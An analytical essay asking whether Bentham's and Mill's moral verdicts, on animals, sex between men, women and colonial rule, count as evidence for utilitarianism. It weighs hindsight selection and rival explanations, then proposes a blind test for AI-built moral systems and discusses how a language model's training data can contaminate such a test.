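Bentham wrote more than 60 manuscript pages on sex between men, which he called "paederasty". According to the editor's abstract to *Offences Against One's Self* (Bentham 1978), the essay is the first known argument for homosexual law reform in England. Bentham argued that these acts did not weaken men or threaten marriage or the size of the population, so the law had no good reason to punish them. An earlier editor kept his manuscripts on the subject from the public, according to *Jeremy Bentham*, the utilitarianism.net profile. The essay was first published in 1978, eleven years after England and Wales legalized private sex between men over 21.

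Bentham's best-known remarks on animals are in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. As *Bentham's Project of Applied Ethics, c.1780* explains, most of the book was printed in 1780, but he didn't publish it until 1789. He wrote that the important question about animals was whether they could suffer, not whether they could reason or talk.

The record also includes verdicts that utilitarians seldom cite:

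| Date | Author | Verdict | Common view today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780–89 | Bentham | Animals' suffering matters morally | Accepted |
| About 1785 | Bentham | Sex between men should not be a crime | Accepted in Britain |
| 1861 | Mill | "Vigorous despotism" can be right for peoples under colonial rule | Rejected |
| 1869 | Mill | Women should be men's legal equals | Accepted |
| 1873 | James Fitzjames Stephen | Mill was wrong about the equality of women | Rejected |

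Mill worked for the East India Company for 35 years, so he had practical experience of the colonial rule he defended. Stephen, a judge, was a utilitarian too.

Utilitarianism.net says that utilitarian reasoning helped Bentham, Mill and Henry Sidgwick escape many of the prejudices of their time, though it adds that this record is not strictly an argument for the theory. Peter Singer gave similar examples in an interview, including opposition to slavery and support for women's rights and prison reform. He presents utilitarianism as something that moves people to act.

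Singer's version may be right, but it doesn't show that utilitarianism is true, because people have also devoted their lives to terrible causes. And if we say we should believe the theory because believing it has good results, we are already judging beliefs by their results, as a utilitarian would.

### Successes chosen in hindsight

The better version of the argument treats later moral opinion as evidence of what is right, and Bentham's verdicts as predictions of that opinion. One problem is that people chose the examples after they knew which verdicts later opinion had come to share.

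Suppose that any unorthodox moral proposal from the 1780s had a 20% chance of becoming common opinion, whatever theory it came from. If a philosopher made only five such proposals, the chance that all five would succeed would be 1 in 3,125, so we would be impressed if they did. But if he made 30 and his admirers list the five that succeeded, his record needs no special explanation, because the chance of at least five successes in 30 is about 74%.

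Bentham proposed many reforms, including the Panopticon, a prison in which inmates would never know whether a guard was watching them. Many people now find the idea sinister. To judge his record fairly, we would have to list all his unorthodox proposals before checking what became of them.

The same problem arises in choosing which utilitarians to count. Bentham and Mill may be famous partly because so many of their proposals succeeded, whereas few people now read Stephen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The History of Utilitarianism* describes an early religious utilitarian who argued that we must consider animal suffering, but says that other religious utilitarians tended to be less radical. They shared much of Bentham's theory without reaching his conclusions. Even if we counted them all, we would have only a handful of people, many of whom influenced one another.

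### Other explanations for the record

Bentham's theory may not have caused his verdicts. He recalled becoming aware of the position of women at 11, long before he had a moral theory. He may have been an unusually sympathetic person who was drawn both to reform and to a theory that counts everyone's suffering.

Bentham's surroundings may also have helped him reach these verdicts. The Irish parliament passed a law against cruelty to animals in 1635, and Massachusetts passed one in 1641. Humphrey Primatt published a religious case for mercy to animals in 1776, and Mary Wollstonecraft defended the rights of women in 1792, before Mill was born. A moral theorist in Britain could have picked up these causes from others, whatever theory he held.

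This explanation works less well for the essay on sex between men, since nobody in England is known to have made the argument before. But France's revolutionary assembly reached the same verdict for other reasons. In 1791 it adopted a penal code that left sodomy out, two years after proclaiming the natural rights of man, an idea Bentham dismissed as "nonsense on stilts". If a theory of natural rights and a theory that rejects them both lead to the same correct verdict, the verdict isn't evidence for one over the other.

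Immanuel Kant's record is mixed as well. He condemned sex between men and wrote racist remarks. But in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he attacked European colonialism, which Mill was still defending more than 60 years later. An admirer of Kant could draw up her own list of early verdicts, with his criticism of colonial rule at the top.

Utilitarianism also influenced later opinion. By 1843 a Scottish historian had traced 26 legal reforms to Bentham's arguments. Bentham's unpublished essay could not have persuaded anyone to change the law in 1967, but related ideas reached the public through Mill's *On Liberty*, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew on when he defended legalizing homosexuality in the 1960s. Singer's books have changed many people's views about animals. A utilitarian who takes those views as confirmation is partly counting the theory's effects as evidence for it.

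Even if none of this were so, a verdict would not be proved true because most people now accept it. People in 1785 were also confident in their moral beliefs, and we reject much of what they believed. Someone who thinks moral opinion has improved since then needs a reason other than that it has moved closer to her own views.

### How much came from the principle

It is also unclear how much of Bentham's verdict came from his principle. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, John Worrall argues that it does not matter in itself whether the theory or the evidence came first. He holds that a result supports a theory's central idea when it follows naturally from that idea. If a scientist has to use the result to set an adjustable part of the theory, the result supports only the adjusted version, and only if there is already independent reason to accept the central idea.

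The utilitarian principle of maximizing happiness doesn't by itself settle whether sex between men should be legal. Bentham also needed factual claims about health, marriage and population. A utilitarian who believed that legalization would empty the country could have used the same principle to defend the existing law. Bentham's success may show that he judged the facts better than his contemporaries did, which is not evidence about what we should maximize.

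The claim that animal suffering matters follows more directly. If suffering is bad, it is hard to see why it would be bad only in humans. But the principle leaves much open. In the same passage, Bentham defended eating animals, arguing that we are better off for it and they are no worse off. Singer started from much the same principle and condemned most of the ways we raise animals for food. Since the theory can accommodate both conclusions, it would not be confirmed if either became popular.

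I think Bentham's record is only weak evidence for utilitarianism, because it contains a single good example, and that example has many other possible explanations. In his essay on sex between men, he reached an unpopular conclusion early and kept working through the argument, although he did not publish it.

### A blind test for moral systems

We can avoid some of these problems with an AI-built moral system, because we can arrange the test before we know the results.

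1. **Fix the principles.** The builders publish the principles and name the person or model that will apply them. After that they may not reword anything, add exceptions or explain what a principle "really" meant.
2. **Let other people choose the cases.** Supporters of several rival theories each contribute the same number, so nobody can fill the test with cases that suit one system. This also meets part of Powers's doubt about which cases to hold back, since the builders never had them.
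3. **Record each system's verdicts.** The person or model that applies the principles writes down every answer before anyone collects human judgments.
4. **Ask people who have not seen the principles.** They judge the cases without knowing what any system implies, and judge some of them again a week later so that we can tell how consistent they are.
5. **Test rival systems on the same cases.** These should include established theories and a very simple rule, such as "do whatever the law requires".

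The fourth step matters because knowing a hypothesis in advance can bias the data used to test it. Dellsén (2025) points out in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* that when the hypothesis comes first, a scientist who wants it to succeed has an opportunity to manipulate or invent data to support it. We have less reason to suspect this when the data came first and the scientist built the hypothesis to fit them. In ethics, the bias can arise without any dishonesty, because someone who believes a principle may sincerely judge new cases by it. If the judges have never seen the principles, we get the benefit of prediction without this risk.

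A moral system needs to be compared with its rivals because most moral views agree about most cases. Suppose systems A and B each give yes-or-no verdicts on 300 cases. They agree on 240 of these, and the judges share their verdict on 228. On the other 60, the judges side with A 40 times and with B 20 times. The overall scores, 89% for A and 83% for B, are close because they include the 240 cases on which the systems agree. Only the 60 disputed cases can show which system is better, and the judges sided with A on two-thirds of them. If the judges had been equally likely to side with either system, a split at least that uneven would have happened only about 1% of the time.

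### Bentham would have failed it

If someone had run this test in London in 1785, Bentham's principle would have lost marks for the verdict people now praise, because most of the judges would have disagreed with it.

One possible remedy is to seal a system's predictions and compare them with moral opinion in fifty years, much as Bentham's essay stayed unpublished until 1978. If nobody read the predictions, they could not influence the result. But the test would take fifty years, and later opinion might still be wrong.

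A quicker test is whether a system predicts how people change their minds when they are better informed. Suppose we had given a random half of the judges in 1785 good evidence that sex between men did not harm health or reduce the population. If those judges had become more lenient than the others, we would have had some reason to think that the common verdict depended on factual mistakes. A system that had predicted which verdicts would change would deserve more credit than one that only matched the original verdicts. This test would not settle a dispute between people who agree on all the facts.

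### Cases the model has already read

The blind test assumes that the builders have not seen the cases, which is hard to guarantee when the builder is a language model. If the model was trained on recent text, that text probably included the claim that homosexuality should not be a crime, along with Bentham's essay and many discussions of it. If the model's principles then imply that verdict, the result does not count as a prediction, even if the user left every case about sexuality out of the prompt.

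Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, imagine a scientist who secretly gathers evidence, adjusts her theory to fit it, and then publicly predicts that the evidence will appear. A language model could do the same without anyone intending to deceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when a theorist already knew a result, it can be hard to tell whether she tailored her theory to it, since she may have done so unconsciously. It is at least as hard to tell with a model trained on a large share of everything people have published.

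The overlap is not always obvious. The training data may contain the exact case, which we can sometimes find by searching for its wording. They may contain the same case with different details, such as a runaway train instead of a trolley. Or they may contain nothing like it but reveal enough about how people judge that the model can guess their verdict on almost anything. Even a case written yesterday is then not entirely new to the model, which may choose principles that suit the judges' outlook.

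Writing fresh cases after the model's training has finished, and keeping them offline, would keep exact copies out of its training data. To detect disguised copies, we could compare how far the AI-built system's score and an older system's score fall between published cases and fresh ones. Suppose the AI-built system matches 92% of people's verdicts on published cases and 74% on fresh ones. Some of that drop may be because the fresh cases are harder. If a set of principles written in 1785 drops only from 70% to 66% on the same cases, difficulty probably accounts for about four points of the AI system's 18-point fall, and we should suspect that earlier exposure accounts for most of the other 14.

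Neither precaution removes the model's general knowledge of moral opinion. To remove it, we would need a model trained only on older text, such as the pre-1780 one, which could not have read what people came to think later. Its principles could genuinely predict the verdict on sex between men. We would still have to count every verdict they implied, including the ones we now find appalling.
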